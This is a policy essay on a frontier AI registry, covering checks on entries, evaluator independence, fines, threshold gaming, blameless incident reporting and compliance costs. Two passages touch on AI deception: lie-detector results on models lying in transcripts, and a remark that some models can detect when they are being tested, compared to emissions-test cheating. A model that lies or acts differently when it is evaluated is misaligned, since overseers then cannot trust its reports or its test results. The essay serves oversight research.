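The failure at the lowest level of access is partly due to the experiment's design, since a bare yes or no doesn't show what input produced it. But a registry entry has the same weakness. Someone who reads that 12 percent of attacks succeeded can't tell whether the developer ran the test on the version it named, or ran it at all. Registry readers are worse off than the auditor in the experiment, who could at least send queries.

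Outsiders can check some entries by repeating the test on the public version of the model. When Goyal's team estimated how differently a model treats two groups, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 generally cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. So a registry that records the exact version and test would let outsiders check a published rate without the developer's help. They couldn't do this for unreleased models or for tests run with the safeguards off.

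Lies told by the model itself are harder to rule out. Across four large language models, the team's lie detectors averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, and 0.98 when they could also use one internal layer. With full access, however, the average fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie the detectors were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. A registry entry recording that an auditor checked for deception would therefore mean little unless it also recorded which kinds.

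Inspectors can detect widespread false entries by comparing a random sample with the company's internal records, but they would probably miss a single false entry, even an important one. Fifty models with 27 fields each would produce 1,350 entries. If a tenth of them were false, an inspector who checked 30 at random would have about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96. If only one were false, the chance of finding it would be 30 in 1,350, or about 2 percent.

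An employee is more likely to expose a single lie. In a letter reported by Computer Weekly, current and former AI company employees asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organization. Until that existed, they wanted the freedom to raise concerns publicly. SB 53 has since specifically protected employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to offer them an anonymous internal channel. An engineer on another team would have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

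### Who checks the checkers

Independent evaluators can see more than the registry's readers, but their independence is open to question. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff who take part.

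More than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations. The letter calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. The Forum also has a detailed standard called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, and points out that evaluators may soften their findings because they want the company to invite them back.

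A ban on payment wouldn't fix that last problem, because the reward is access. It would be better for the regulator to assign evaluators from a licensed list, so that they couldn't lose the next job over an unfavorable report. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers but leave each developer to hire its own. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on how independent the verifiers were.

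### Penalties for false entries

SB 53 already forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. But its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a company has a 5 percent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty for a single false entry is at most $50,000, which is trivial for a large developer.

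McKernon's team prefer fines based on a share of yearly revenue, and note that EU privacy law allows fines of up to 4 percent. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, a 4 percent fine would be $400 million, and the average cost of the same lie would be $20 million. The July FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $1 million per violation per day. If that applied to an entry that stayed false for 90 days, the average cost would be $4.5 million. Lawsuits and lost customers could add to these average costs, and better inspection would raise them.

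McKernon's plan relies mainly on a rule that businesses may use only registered models, much as banks must verify their customers' identities, with fines as a secondary tool. Customers would then do much of the enforcement, and the rule could start 6 to 12 months after the registry opened so that businesses had time to learn about it. The rule would give developers a strong incentive to register but not to report truthfully, because a phone maker, for example, can confirm that a model has a registry number but cannot tell whether the developer made up the test results.

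### Gaming without lying

Companies can also mislead readers with accurate entries. McKernon's team cite the large fine Volkswagen paid for installing software to cheat emissions tests. Measurements from such a test can be correct and still misrepresent the car on the road. Language models could cause a similar problem even if the developer doesn't intend it, because some can detect when they are being tested. Regulators can reduce the risk by changing tests regularly and comparing the results with incidents after release.

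Thresholds give companies a reason to split their work. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25, then updates it four times using 1.5 × 10^25 each time, for a total of 1.4 × 10^26. California counts later fine-tuning, so its law would cover the model after the second update. The July FRONTIER Act counts only "substantial" modifications. If every update fell short of that standard, the official total would stay at 8 × 10^25 and the law would never cover the model. Officials would have 180 days to define "substantial", and they could prevent this by adding up all the small updates since the last full entry.

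Splitting the company would be harder. The bill combines a developer's revenue and spending with those of its affiliates over three years, so moving a model to a subsidiary wouldn't help.

Registering each version of a model separately can also hide incidents, because 12 versions with one incident each look better than one model with 12. If every entry lists the version it replaced, researchers can add up the incidents across versions.

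### Reporting without blame

A company will want to file fewer incident reports the more the public and regulators hold them against it. Aviation has a well-established way to encourage reporting. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and other workers can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA can't use them to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

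This approach wouldn't replace a registry. People choose whether to file, so the number of reports can't show how common a problem is. Removing names also removes the link between an incident, a company and a version, which is what an auditor most needs. Aviation therefore has separate, mandatory reporting for accidents.

Frontier AI could have the same two channels. Serious incidents would go into the public registry under the developer's name. Detailed accounts of near misses would go to a body with no power to punish, which would publish the lessons without names. The registry would record only the number of near misses each developer had per quarter. The regulator should fine companies for late or missing reports, not for having incidents.

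Companies would still have to worry about lawsuits, which McGregor identifies as a reason they avoid writing down what went wrong. Federal law bars people who sue for damages after a plane crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about its cause as evidence. A similar rule for AI incident reports would reduce the legal risk of candor, but it would be fair to victims only if they could still obtain the underlying logs.

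### Who pays

Frontier developers could easily afford to file. US health officials estimated in the Final Rule for ClinicalTrials.gov that posting one trial's results takes about 40 hours. At that rate, a developer that released 10 versions a year would need 400 hours, about a fifth of one employee's time. Legal review could make that several times higher, but even 10 times as much work would occupy only two employees at a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Running the tests costs far more, but large developers already have to assess catastrophic risks.

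The objection is stronger for small developers. The lower threshold that McKernon's team propose for specialist models in dangerous fields could cover some models from university labs. Two months of work would be a real burden for a team of five, and basing fines on revenue would not reduce it. Small teams could instead file a short entry with the model's name, its purpose, a contact and any safety tests they had already done. The FRONTIER Act makes a similar distinction by reserving its outside verifiers for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

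Secrecy can hurt small companies more than paperwork does, because a startup can comply with a published rule without knowing anyone in government. Nolan (2026) describes critics' fears that the unpublished White House framework will quietly determine who gets a head start. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

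Regulators may have trouble finding people to read the filings. McKernon's team want governments to run the registry themselves, so that officials build technical expertise. They warn that outsourcing can create conflicts of interest, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft.

Only a few readers would probably be needed at first. California's attorney general has cited 80 known AI incidents, and if each took an investigator a full week, two people could finish within a year. Hiring people who can understand the logs will be difficult, since AI companies want the same people and can pay them more. Incidents will also increase, which is why the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others treats sorting the urgent ones from the rest as one of California's most important early choices.

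Publishing the registry would reduce this cost, because outsiders would do for free some of the reading that the regulator's staff would otherwise have to do. Oxford researchers built the tracker that identifies overdue clinical trials, and a nonprofit watchdog found the 12 risk ratings missing from OpenAI's system cards.
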